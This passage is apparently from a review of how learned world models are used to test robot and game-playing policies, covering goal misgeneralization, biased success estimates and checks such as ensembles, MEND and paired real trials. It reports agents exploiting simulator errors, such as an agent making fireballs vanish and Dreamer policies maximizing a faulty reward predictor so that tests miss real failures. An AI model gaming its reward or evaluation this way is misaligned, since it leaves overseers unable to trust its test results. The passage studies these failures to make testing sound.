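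The simulated paths are also only roughly right. After 30 steps, the average error in standardized units was 0.62 for Parking, compared with 0.91 for a prediction that repeats the average training episode. The corresponding errors were 0.48 and 0.53 for Humanoid, and 0.55 and 0.60 for DonkeyCar. On DonkeyCar, the imagined car sometimes keeps driving past the point where the real one crashes. The researchers reasonably argue that a ranking doesn't need accurate paths, since the simulator checks the result anyway. However, a goal test does need accurate paths because it uses them as evidence.

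### Too strict with familiar policies, too generous with strange ones

Veo's predicted success rates were too low. Adding a few points to each would correct them only if the error were about the same for every policy. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) found that a world model can underestimate success in some cases and overestimate it in others.

For the method later named WorldGym, researchers trained a video world model on recordings of nine kinds of robot and on data from LIBERO, a conventional robot simulator. The LIBERO data included runs of the policy OpenVLA. They ran OpenVLA inside the world model and used the language model GPT-4o to judge from a sample of frames whether each task had succeeded. To create unfamiliar behavior, they added random noise to OpenVLA's actions. The true success rates came from LIBERO, so the comparison doesn't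 involve a real robot.

| Policy | Tasks | True success rate | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Spatial | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| OpenVLA | Object | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| OpenVLA | Long | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| OpenVLA with a little noise | All | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| OpenVLA with more noise | All | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| OpenVLA with a lot of noise | All | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The world model underestimated the success rate of the familiar policy, OpenVLA, on every group of tasks and overestimated the rates of all three noisy ones. Quevedo and colleagues conclude that the rankings are still correct, but this is true only if OpenVLA and the noisy policies are ranked separately. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, OpenVLA's true success rate is 0.67 and its predicted rate is 0.42. The predicted rate for the slightly noisy version is 0.50, so the world model ranks it above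 the original, even though the original actually succeeds about seven times as often. Across these four policies, the MMRV is 0.29.

The predictions for the noisy policies are imprecise, with a standard error of 0.15 for the first, so the reversal could be due to chance. But a real gap of more than 55 percentage points has mostly disappeared in the predictions. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns more generally that agreement depends on which policies the researchers tested, and that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states.

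Quevedo and colleagues think the world model is more likely to wrongly show success when the actions are unfamiliar. GPT-4o, which judged the outcomes, is probably not the cause, since it very rarely mistook a failure for a success in real recordings. A robot dataset consists largely of competent attempts, so a model that partly ignores unfamiliar actions will tend to show the task going well. With familiar actions, the more common problem seems to be that objects vanish or change in the gripper, which makes a competent policy fail in simulation.

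In *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer*, Jain, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found that world models underestimate how well policies perform on tasks that are scarce in the models' training data. They trained a world model on DROID, a large collection of recordings from one type of robot arm, and tested it on five tasks in their laboratory, such as stacking bowls, putting a towel in a basket and pouring coffee beans. They compared 20 real attempts per task with simulated ones, using the standard π0.5 policy and a version with further training.

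| World model | Pearson correlation | MMRV | Typical error in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World, an earlier model | 0.55 | 0.215 | 0.41 |
| WEAVER, trained only on DROID | 0.56 | 0.155 | 0.36 |
| WEAVER, after further training on the five tasks | 0.86 | 0.035 | 0.19 |

The further training used 50 real attempts at each task by π0.5 itself. It brought a large improvement, but the predicted success rate was still typically off by 19 percentage points. A tester who wanted to avoid real trials would have to skip this training and accept the accuracy in the second row. Pouring beans was particularly hard for the models trained only on DROID, probably because the dataset contains few similar examples.

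These simulations replay the actions that the policy took in the real trials, so the policy never reacts to a predicted image. This tests only whether the model predicts the right consequences for given actions. Replaying may also add to the underrating. If the simulated gripper misses the towel by a centimeter, the recorded actions continue unchanged, whereas a policy that could see the miss might try again. A goal test can't use replays, because the recorded actions would have to come from the environment that the tester wants to avoid.

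Ma and colleagues trained robot policies and compared their real successes and failures with their results inside several world models on four tasks, such as putting a banana in a basket and folding paper boxes. Three models from a public competition often overestimated success because their videos looked plausible even when the actions were poor. The team's own model, GigaWorld-1, produced success rates much closer to the real ones.

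The same study shows that a poorly chosen measure can favor a useless model. People scored simulated episodes from the competition from 0 to 3, mainly by whether the outcome matched the real one. A measure of how steady the background stays had a correlation of −0.45 with these scores, since a frozen video has a perfectly steady background but ignores every action. Measures of how well the robot and objects keep their appearance had correlations of up to 0.88, partly because the human scores also reward clean-looking video.

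The direction of the error depends on the model, how familiar the task is and how the policy behaves, so testers can't apply a single correction. Quevedo and colleagues found the largest overestimates for behavior that is rare in the world model's data, and a policy pursuing the wrong goal may behave that way.

### Few tests in new configurations

Most studies that report close agreement between simulated and real outcomes tested policies in configurations much like those in the world model's training data. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) built a world model that stays stable for more than ten minutes, and found that policies' performance in it correlated strongly with their real performance. But they trained the model on recordings of the same tasks they used for the comparison.

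| Study | What chooses the actions | Source of true outcomes | Configurations compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | The policy | Real robot | Familiar scenes and four kinds of edited scene |
| Xu and colleagues | An imitation of the policy | Conventional simulators | Familiar, rare and new configurations |
| Quevedo and colleagues | The policy, with and without noise | Conventional simulator | Familiar tasks only |
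| Jain and colleagues | Recorded actions | Real robot | Five tasks, before and after training on them |
| Ma and colleagues | The policy | Real robot | New episodes of familiar tasks only |
| Wang and colleagues | The policy | Real robot | Familiar tasks only |

Ma and colleagues show GigaWorld-1 simulating scenes with containers of a different color, other kinds of food and new table surfaces, including a case in which the food spills. These are selected examples without success rates. Only the first study in the table both ran the policy itself in deliberately altered scenes and compared the results with those from a real robot.

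None of the six papers reports how often a policy pursued the same goal in simulation as in reality. They compare only successes and failures, so a policy that pursued the wrong goal can't be distinguished from one that lacked skill. Choromanski and colleagues could probably measure this with little extra work if they kept recordings of the real trials. For each simulated and real episode with an unfamiliar object, they would need to note which object the gripper approached first, then count how often the simulated and real choices match.

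## Whether shared training data hides the failures being sought

A world model's errors may be related to the policy's errors, because the two often learn from the same records. A sceptic could argue that this defeats the whole test:

1. A policy adopts a proxy goal because its training data never separated the proxy from the intended goal.
2. The world model learned from the same data.
3. So the world model cannot reliably simulate or score a configuration that separates the two goals.
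4. So a clean result in that configuration is no reassurance.

The argument fits CoinRun well if the world model learns from the policy's own log, because then neither has been trained on examples of a coin away from the wall. But each step of the argument has exceptions, which a tester may be able to use.

### When the data does separate the goals

A policy can adopt a proxy goal even when its training data contains evidence against it. In a maze game built by Langosco and colleagues, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy, though the agent picked up keys thousands of times without being rewarded for it. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest,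 although half the keys were useless.

The policy could learn the wrong goal because it only had to choose actions that earned a lot of reward overall. A world model's reward head has to predict the reward at every step, so it would make an error each time it predicted a reward for picking up a key. A world model could therefore learn the right rule from the same records from which the policy learned the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues didn't train a world model, so this is untested.

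This exception doesn't help when situations that separate the goals are missing altogether. The training methods in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* look for levels that separate the goals and train on them more often. The paper lists world models as one place where this training could happen, but it assumes a reliable reward signal in those levels. It says other assumptions may be necessary if no level available before deployment separates the goals.

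### World models with wider experience

The second premise is false if the world model has trained on more data than the policy. *DREAMSTEER* (Cui, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to correct a robot policy while it is running. The policy, π0, generates five short sequences of movements, and the system adds eight simple ones, such as moving left or closing the gripper. A world model predicts the camera images that would follow each sequence, and a value model scores how far each one advances the written instruction. The robot then carries out the highest-scoring sequence.

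The policy, world model and value model had different training data. The policy learned from DROID, a collection of robot arm recordings. The world model trained on DROID and on data from other kinds of robot and from human hands. The value model was built on a general vision-language model. Cui and colleagues argue that an object new to the policy may therefore still be familiar to the other two models.

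The test used a new laboratory and four objects, including a whiteboard eraser, that differed from those in the policy's training data, with 20 attempts for each object. The policy alone succeeded in 23.75 percent of attempts. Ranking only the policy's suggestions raised this to 42.5 percent, and the full system reached 66.25 percent. Choosing at random from the same 13 sequences never succeeded, so the ranking was essential.

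A second experiment is closer to a goal test, because it measured how often the robot touched or tried to grasp the object named in the instruction. The system raised this rate from 38.75 to 56.25 percent.

These results are encouraging, but Cui and colleagues didn't check whether the test objects appeared in the world model's training data, so their explanation is plausible but unproven. The value model's scores for imagined clips correlated at only 0.66 with its scores for the corresponding real clips. It also sometimes scored the worse action higher when two outcomes looked alike from the single camera.

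Wider data helps only if it contains what the policy's data lacks, and two separate datasets can have the same gap. Most robot recordings show tasks going well. In one test from *MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot world models, researchers asked the video generator Wan 2.2 to show a robot trying and failing to lift a milk carton. It generated a successful lift. The paper attributes this to a learned bias toward success. More recordings of successful lifts would be unlikely to correct that bias.

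### Outcomes that nobody recorded

The third premise's inference from "absent from the data" to "impossible to simulate" is too quick. Kang and colleagues' video models produced mostly plausible scenes for new combinations of objects once the training combinations were varied enough. In *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025), a world model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations still generated realistic failures, such as a robot arm stopping short of its target. These are selected examples, though, and a failure that looks realistic may not match what the robot's actions would really have caused.

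A larger experiment supports the sceptic. A world model can fit its data while ignoring actions if the data shows only one action in each situation. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for models that predict success, then examine whether real models have the problem.

The team took successful demonstrations from the robot simulator LIBERO and altered the actions from some point onward, for example by opening the gripper too early. They ran the altered versions to see which failed, then used a released model, Cosmos Policy, to predict the outcomes. On one group of tasks, it gave 79 percent of the 484 failures a score above 0.5, where 1 means success. Its average score was 0.601 for failures and 0.603 for the matching successes, so it barely distinguished between them.

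Further training on altered demonstrations and their true outcomes cut the 79 percent to between 30 and 43 percent in four training runs. In a separate comparison with 140 failures of each kind, altered demonstrations produced a gap of 0.124 between the scores for successes and failures, while ordinary failures by the policy produced a gap of 0.014. This is possibly because an altered demonstration begins exactly like a successful one, so the model learns two outcomes for the same situation. *DreamTrue* (2026) used similar training and reduced the typical error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. However, someone must first carry out the altered actions in a simulator or on a real robot.

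A goal test changes the scene as well as the actions, and here the evidence is worse. *WorldFailBench* compared seven world models with a conventional simulator on 60 pairs of scenes. The researchers chose pairs in which only the position, angle or size of an object differed, but the policy's true success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. In 400 of 420 comparisons, the world model predicted too small a difference. In one pair, turning a bottle by 20 degrees reduced the policy's true success rate from 100 percent to zero. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change and two predicted a drop of 20 points.

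The same benchmark comes close to measuring errors about goals by sorting failures into planning failures, such as going for the wrong object, and execution failures, such as dropping the right one. The world models' estimates of how often each kind occurred were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average, while two sets of runs in the simulator itself differed by 6 points. In one case, the true run shows the robot dropping a cloth, but the world model shows it trying to grasp the basket. A tester relying on the world model would mistake this execution failure for a planning failure.

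### A reward head that prefers the wrong behavior

The world model may also score a rollout incorrectly even if it simulates every movement correctly. Suppose that a coin is worth 10 points. Let $k$ be 1 at the step when the character touches the coin and 0 otherwise, and let $e$ be 1 at the step when it reaches the end of the level and 0 otherwise. In the standard levels, the two always happen together, so every reward head of the form

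$$\hat r = 10\,\big[w\,k + (1 - w)\,e\big], \qquad 0 \le w \le 1,$$

fits the training data perfectly. Now move the coin to the middle of the level and compare two policies.

| Path | True reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the coin and stops there | 10 | $10w$ |
| Misses the coin and runs to the end | 0 | $10(1-w)$ |

If $w$ is below one half, the reward head gives the wrong behavior the higher score. At $w = 0.1$, running past the coin scores 9 and collecting it scores 1. An automated test would then report the misgeneralizing policy as a success and the correct one as a failure.

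The critic in Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent had this kind of fault, since it assigned high value to the end of the level rather than to the coin. This does not prove that a reward head would have the same fault, because a critic estimates future reward while a reward head predicts the reward at the current step. The agent's policy and critic learned different proxies from the same levels, and a reward head could learn a third.

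Reward models for language models have shown the same fault. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward model trained to pick the odd one out of five foods. In the training examples, four foods always came from one category, such as fruit, and the fifth came from another, so the rule "choose whatever isn't a fruit" worked as well as the intended one. On other categories, the reward model often did no better than chance, probably because it had learned that rule. A version that also trained on unlabeled examples from the new category learned the correct rule, so unlabeled examples of a new situation may sometimes be enough to correct the fault.

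### What a clean result is worth

The simplest reply to the fourth premise is that a tester can ignore the predicted reward and watch where the policy goes. A trained policy normally doesn't receive the reward as an input, so a faulty reward head can't change its path during the test, though a faulty termination head can still cut the episode short, as in the corridor. Armstrong and colleagues' results showed that in CoinRun the path is also much more informative than the score.

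Watching the path solves the scoring problem, but it works only if the coin appears and the character moves correctly. It also takes time, so a tester with thousands of rollouts will want an automatic judge, which can also have blind spots, as Cui and colleagues' value model does.

"No reassurance" is also a matter of degree. Let $m$ be the chance of a clean result when the policy would really fail, and let $f$ be the chance of an alarm when it would not. After a clean result, Bayes' rule gives

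$$\frac{P(\text{fails})}{P(\text{does not fail})} = \frac{P_0(\text{fails})}{P_0(\text{does not fail})} \times \frac{m}{1 - f},$$

where $P_0$ is the tester's estimate before the test. If $m = 1 - f$, a clean result is equally likely either way and the test is worthless.

If a score above 0.5 counts as a clean result, the released model passed 79 percent of real failures on LIBERO and raised a false alarm on 30.5 percent of real successes. A clean result would therefore raise the chance of failure from 50 to 53 percent. After training on altered demonstrations, the model passed 30 percent of failures and raised a false alarm on 38 percent of successes. A clean result would then lower the chance of failure from 50 to about 33 percent, which is some reassurance, but not much. These figures concern single sequences of actions that fail at a task, and Xu, Hu and colleagues didn't test whether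 a policy had the wrong goal.

### Searching for failures also finds errors

A tester rarely knows in advance which configuration will separate the goals, so it is natural to search for one. But the search can't tell a real failure from an error in the world model. Write the predicted risk of configuration $c$ as

$$\hat s(c) = s(c) + \varepsilon(c),$$

where $s$ is the true risk and $\varepsilon$ is the model's error. Picking the highest predictions favors configurations where the error is large and positive. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the largest of 3,000 would typically be about 3.5 standard deviations above the average.

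This produces many false alarms, which are predicted failures that don't actually happen. When Xu and colleagues had DreamTest rank 3,000 fresh parking configurations and ran the top 50 in the real simulator, only 6.6 on average were new failures. Each false alarm wasted one simulator run but did no other harm.

Misses are failures that happen in reality but not in the model. Random choice found about one failure per 100 parking configurations, so the 3,000 candidates probably contained around 30. A perfect ranking would have put all of them in the top 50. On this rough estimate, DreamTest missed more than 20 failures among the 2,950 configurations that nobody ran. Only a real run can expose a miss, and a tester has no particular reason to run a configuration that looks safe in the model.

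An optimizer's goal determines which of the world model's errors it finds. A search for failures tends to find places where the model is too pessimistic, which produces false alarms. Training a policy inside the model rewards success, so it tends to find places where the model is too optimistic. When the same model later tests the policy, these errors cause the test to miss real failures.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) encountered the second problem in *World Models*, where the agent described earlier learned to make monsters' fireballs vanish in the simulation. They trained the world model on 10,000 episodes of random play, then trained a small controller entirely inside it. The score was the number of time steps the agent survived, up to 2,100.

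Their remedy was to make the model more random. The model predicts several possible versions of the next moment, each with a probability, and draws one of them. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. At a higher temperature, a trick that depends on one particular prediction stops working reliably.

| Temperature | Average score in the world model | Average score in the real game |
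|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent had an almost perfect score in the model because the simulation had so little randomness that the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. In the real game, it did slightly worse than random actions, which scored 210. At a temperature of 1.15, the agent did better in the real game than in the model, and at 1.30 the model was too hard for the agent to learn much from.

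Ha and Schmidhuber needed the real game to find the best temperature. Scores in the model fell steadily as the temperature rose, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have chosen 0.10, the setting that scored worst in the real game.

Random rollouts can also help a tester, because a failure that appears in only one of many is more likely to be a fluke. DreamTest's rankings were significantly worse for all three agents when it used a single rollout instead of averaging several. But randomness can only vary what the model has learned. If every training level had the coin at the wall, a higher temperature would add noise to the model's predictions without adding information about what happens when the coin is elsewhere.

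### Policies trained inside the model that tests them

Failures are hardest to find when a policy is trained inside a world model, as in Dreamer, and later tested in the same model. All four premises apply most strongly in this case. The world model learns only from the policy's own experience, and the policy receives the model's internal states instead of the screen. If the encoder leaves out a coin in an unusual place, the coin is missing from both the simulation and the policy's input. The rollout then looks like an ordinary level in which the policy correctly runs to the end.

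*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes DreamerV3 as training its policy "against the world model", which includes the reward predictor, so the policy learns to maximize the predicted reward $\hat r$. If the reward predictor has learned to reward reaching the end of the level instead of the intended goal, the policy will learn to go there. Scoring the policy with the same predictor then checks only whether it learned to maximize $\hat r$, and the further the policy's goal is from the intended one, the less the score will show the mismatch.

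The policy has also had many chances to learn to exploit the model's errors. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) warns that an agent has an incentive to exploit a model's blind spots when the model supplies the agent's reward.

Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, measured how well such failures can stay hidden. Kieto trained a policy inside a learned model of a battle game with two teams of five heroes, and used real games to check its progress and retrain the model. In early runs, the policy repeatedly went from winning about 30 of 60 real games to winning 8 or fewer within four to six training updates. During one such collapse, none of the quantities measured inside the model tracked real wins closely. Predicted reward had a correlation of only 0.23 with real wins, compared with 0.84 for the number of kills in real games. Kills tracked wins because the policy was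 learning to stop fighting, which looked like a good strategy in the model.

The world model predicted about the right number of destroyed towers on its original training data, but 1.79 times the true number in the final policy's own games. Retraining it on the newest real games reduced this to 1.16 times. A policy trained with the updated model, a penalty for drifting too far from the best policy so far, and no penalty for dying won 70 percent of its real games from one side of the map. It won none from the other side, where the game's built-in policy also always loses to itself. The results come from one game and mostly from single training runs.

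Dreamer agents normally also retrain their world model on new experience, which corrects errors in the places the policy visits. But the coin is always at the wall in standard CoinRun levels, so the new experience never includes a level with the coin elsewhere, which would reveal the policy's goal.

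## How to tell when a simulated test can be trusted

Suppose a tester uses a world model to run a policy in 1,000 configurations, and in the real environment the policy would fail in 20 of them. The model flags 80 percent of the true failures and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 980.

| | Would really fail | Would not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |

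Only 16 of the 114 flagged configurations actually fail. The test is still useful, because running real trials on those 114 finds 16 of the 20 failures. The failure rate among the unflagged configurations is about 0.5 percent, compared with 2 percent overall.

Now suppose the model flags only 10 percent of the true failures, the same share it flags of the other configurations. Then 2 of the 100 flags are real, and 18 of the 900 unflagged configurations fail. The failure rate is 2 percent in both groups, the same as before the test, so a clean result carries no information. This model produces about as many flags as the useful one (100 instead of 114), so the tester can't tell them apart by counting flags.

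Researchers found that several world models are biased toward showing success, and this bias can cause such misses. Xu, Hu and colleagues report that training a model on altered demonstrations increased the share of failures it caught from 53 to 70 percent, with false alarms on 10 percent of successes. In the example above, that would lower the failure rate among unflagged configurations from 1.1 to 0.7 percent. But the model made these predictions three quarters of the way through episodes that were in its training data.

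The value of a flag also depends on how common failures are. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the final DonkeyCar agent failed in 12.8 percent of configurations and the parking agent in 1.4 percent. With the detection rates in the table, about 54 percent of DonkeyCar flags and only 10 percent of parking flags would be real failures.

Real trials can show how many failures the model misses, but this takes a lot of them. If $n$ independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as

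$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

at 95 percent confidence. As the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out, that is 13.9 percent after 20 trials. Confirming a rate below 0.5 percent would take about 600 trials without a single failure. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper signs that a simulation is unreliable, and for ways to learn more from each real trial.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

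One common sign is disagreement among several models trained to make the same prediction. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, trained five small networks alongside a Dreamer-style world model. Each network predicts a code for the next image from the current state $s$ and action $a$. If network $k$ predicts $\mu_k(s,a)$ and $\bar\mu(s,a)$ is the average of all $K$ predictions, their disagreement is

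$$D(s,a) = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big\|\mu_k(s,a) - \bar\mu(s,a)\big\|^2.$$

The networks start with different random weights and receive the data in different orders, so their predictions tend to differ where there is no data, but they nearly match where there is plenty. Disagreement shrinks with enough data even if the environment is random, because all the networks learn the same average outcome. High disagreement therefore suggests missing data rather than a naturally unpredictable event.

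Suppose that five networks, trained only with the coin in cell 10 of the ten-cell corridor, predict the reward for touching a coin in cell 4. If two predict 1 and three predict 0, the tester can see from their disagreement of 0.3 that the data doesn't settle the rule. But "reaching cell 10 gives the reward" may be the easier rule for all five to learn. They would then all predict 0, so the tester would see no disagreement even if touching the coin actually earns the reward and all five are wrong.

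Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, found this kind of shared error in Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. They trained three models to predict the codes produced by the same fixed, pretrained image encoder, then changed the environment partway through 200 runs. The models predicted one step at a time and kept receiving real images, so they could have detected the change. The table compares each changed run with the same run without the change, where 1 means no difference.

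| Change | Error in the block's position | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Different lighting, same physics | 1.04 | 1.13 |

(The 1.04 is a measurement error, since the block moved exactly as before.)

On the slippery floor, the error almost tripled while disagreement fell by about a quarter. An alarm set to go off in 5 percent of unchanged runs went off in only 2 percent of the slippery-floor runs. The harmless change in lighting raised disagreement more than either change in the physics.

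The three models agreed because they all ignored the earlier images, which show how the block is moving. In their training data, the block moved only when the pusher touched it and friction never varied, so the latest image and the action were nearly enough to predict the next step. Khan and Šiljak replaced the earlier images with copies of the latest one, which removed every sign of the block's motion. On the slippery floor, where that motion matters most, this changed the prediction error by less than 3 percent.

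They argue that a more diverse ensemble would not solve the problem, because none of its members would use the evidence. The argument is convincing for models that differ only in their starting weights. But they didn't test models with different encoders or training data, and a model trained with several levels of friction might well have disagreed with the others. Their ensemble was also small and briefly trained, although a fully trained model ignored the block's motion too.

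Disagreement was more useful in familiar conditions. For one-step predictions, its rank correlation with the error in the block's position was 0.56, but this fell to 0.22 by the fifteenth step of an imagined rollout.

In Dreamer-style models, ensemble disagreement can fall even as the error grows. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) examined 50-step rollouts in four simulated control tasks, using an ensemble of five. When a rollout started in an unfamiliar state, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level of familiar states, while the predicted body positions moved further from the true ones. The paper presents evidence that the model pulls rollouts toward situations common in its training data, where the ensemble agrees. The models also predicted too much reward, probably because the agent did well in those common situations.

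This is a serious problem for the moved-coin test, because the simulation might turn the edited level into an ordinary one within a few steps, after which every member of the ensemble would confidently predict an ordinary level. A tester should look at disagreement at every step, especially the first few, instead of averaging it over the rollout. Even this check may miss some unfamiliar states. Berger and colleagues picked their unfamiliar states by their high disagreement, so the experiment doesn't show how often an ensemble's members agree from the first step when the state is unfamiliar.

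Comparing predictions with real observations avoids the problem of shared errors. On Push-T's slippery floor, the gap between the predicted and actual image codes doubled even though disagreement fell. *When World Models Lie* (2026) uses such gaps to make a robot more cautious as it runs. A tester needs some real observations from the new configuration to make this comparison, but a short recording might be enough to reveal a large error.

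### Finding the wrong part of a prediction

Disagreement gives a warning but doesn't say which prediction is right. Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *MEND*, developed a method that also locates the suspect part of a predicted state and tries to correct it. Their world model represents each image as a grid of 196 codes, one for each patch. A separate network learns what normally follows a given state:

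1. It receives a real state $z_t$ and the real next state with random noise added.
2. It learns which way to move the noisy codes to bring them back toward a valid next state. Its output is called the score, $s_\theta$.
3. After training, it receives the world model's prediction $\hat z$ in place of the noisy state.

If $\sigma$ is the noise level, the estimated correction is

$$\hat z_{\text{corrected}} = \hat z + \sigma^2\, s_\theta(\hat z \mid z_t).$$

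A large score suggests that the prediction is wrong. The size of the score for each patch shows where the error is, and its direction shows how to change the codes. MEND corrects the codes in several small steps and has to repeat this at every step of a rollout, because the benefit of a single correction disappears immediately.

Alrasheed and colleagues tested MEND in two simulated navigation tasks. It ranked a wrong prediction as more suspect than a correct one 80 percent of the time in one task and 69 percent in the other, where guessing would give 50 percent. But the researchers counted the half of the predictions with the larger errors as wrong, so this doesn't show how well MEND catches rare, serious mistakes. MEND located errors fairly well, scoring 0.71 and 0.87 where guessing scores 0.50. Its corrections improved nearly every prediction, but only slightly, reducing the average error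 by 6.4 and 3.0 percent.

Locating errors may be more useful to a tester than correcting them. In a CoinRun level, a flaw in the sky doesn't matter much, but a suspected error around the coin is a good reason to discard the rollout.

MEND is better suited to detecting impossible events, such as a wall that dissolves, than events that are possible but wrong. It checks whether the next state could follow from the current one, but not whether it follows from the action taken. If the policy presses "right" and the simulated character steps left toward the coin, MEND may not flag the error. Another check, which infers the action from the two states, did no better than chance.

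MEND could also reject a correct prediction. Its network learns from real transitions, and Alrasheed and colleagues tested it in the environments those transitions came from. If the coin was always at the wall in those transitions, MEND might treat a correct prediction of a coin elsewhere as an error and change it. Hansen and Wang's warning signals may also be unreliable on unfamiliar tasks, since their correlations with rollout error came only from familiar ones.

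### Collecting data where the model is worst

An imperfect warning signal is safer for choosing new training data than for approving a simulated test. In data selection, a false alarm leads to an unnecessary recording, and a miss leaves the model no worse than before. But if a tester uses the signal to approve a test, a miss can leave a real failure undetected.

Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, use disagreement to decide which environments a world model should train on. A low average error can hide a large error in a few configurations, so they try to reduce the worst one. Let $\theta$ be a configuration, $T$ the true dynamics and $\hat T$ the learned dynamics. The aim is

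$$\min_{\hat T}\; \max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z,a}\Big[\text{TV}\big(\hat T(\cdot \mid z, a),\; T(\cdot \mid z, a)\big)\Big],$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any event. The states $z$ and actions $a$ come from an exploration policy that looks for large errors.

The WAKER algorithm can't calculate this error without knowing the true dynamics, so it estimates it from an ensemble's disagreement. For each new episode, it picks a configuration at random 20 percent of the time. Otherwise, it is more likely to pick configurations with high estimated error. The exploration policy collects an episode in the chosen configuration, the world model trains on it, and WAKER updates its estimates.

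Rigter and colleagues prove that a small worst-case error limits how far a policy trained in the model can fall short of the best possible one. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step and a discount factor $\gamma$, the shortfall is at most $4\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the error. This guarantee is weak in practice. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the multiplier is 39,600, but the total discounted reward can't exceed 100, so the guarantee is useful only if the error is below about 0.25 percent.

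The experimental results are more encouraging. In one task, an agent sorts colored blocks in rooms of different sizes. The researchers trained world models on rooms chosen in different ways, then trained policies inside each model and averaged their scores in the worst 10 of 100 random rooms. Choosing training rooms at random gave a score of 0.40, and choosing them with WAKER gave 0.71. Training only on the most complex room gave 0.24, so difficult examples alone were not enough. WAKER also reduced the world model's image errors on the worst tenth of trajectories.

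In rooms with one more block than any in training, the average score across tasks rose from 0.33 to 0.53. But like the Procgen scores, this measures how well the policies perform, not how accurate the simulation is.

The actions in the recordings mattered as much as the choice of rooms. When WAKER collected data with random actions, the sorting score was only 0.007. The successful version used the exploration method of Sekar and colleagues. This method uses imagined rollouts to find action sequences with high disagreement, then carries them out in the real environment. The new recordings go into the training data, and the process repeats.

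WAKER has two weaknesses for a tester. First, if all the models in the ensemble agree on a wrong prediction about a configuration, WAKER won't favor that configuration, and it may appear only in the 20 percent of episodes chosen at random. Second, someone has to list what can vary and be able to set up each variation. If the coin's position isn't on the list, WAKER will never move the coin. The method makes most sense where no editable simulator exists, as with a robot's table that a person can rearrange by hand.

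### Correcting many simulations with a few real trials

Better data can reduce a world model's errors, but some will remain. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) shows how to estimate a policy's average real performance despite these errors. The method runs the policy in many simulated configurations and repeats a small number of them in reality. The difference between the paired results shows how far off the simulator is on average.

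Let $Y_i$ be the real outcome in configuration $i$ and $f_i$ the simulated one, both between 0 and 1. With $n$ paired trials and $N$ further simulations, the simplest version of the estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=n+1}^{n+N} f_j}_{\text{simulated average}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i)}_{\text{correction}}.$$

The outcome can be something other than success at the task. For a goal test, it could be 1 if the policy heads for the coin and 0 if it doesn't.

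For example, suppose that a policy heads for the coin in 58 percent of 1,000 simulated levels. The tester also runs it in 50 other levels, both in simulation and in reality, with these results:

| | Real: heads for the coin | Real: does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated: heads for the coin** | 30 | 1 |
| **Simulated: does not** | 5 | 14 |

The policy headed for the coin in 35 of the real trials and 31 of the simulated ones. The correction is $(35 - 31)/50 = 0.08$, so the estimate is $0.58 + 0.08 = 0.66$.

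Using the usual normal approximation, the 95 percent confidence interval is 66 percent plus or minus 10 points. The 50 real trials alone would give 70 percent plus or minus 13. Getting down to 10 points without simulation would take about 80 real trials. (Badithela and colleagues use a more careful calculation that remains valid for small samples, and a second version of the estimate that uses the simulations more efficiently.)

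The gain depends on how closely the paired results match. A simulator that was always wrong by the same amount would be easy to correct. But if the paired results had differed in 12 of the 50 levels instead of 6, with the same average correction, the interval would have been plus or minus 14 points, which is wider than the interval from the real trials alone.

Badithela and colleagues found the same pattern in 60 paired trials in which a robot arm picked up toy kitchen objects, though they used a conventional physics simulator rather than a learned world model.

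| Policy | Correlation between paired results | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one object | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | About −0.05 | None |

They suggest trying the method with video world models in future work.

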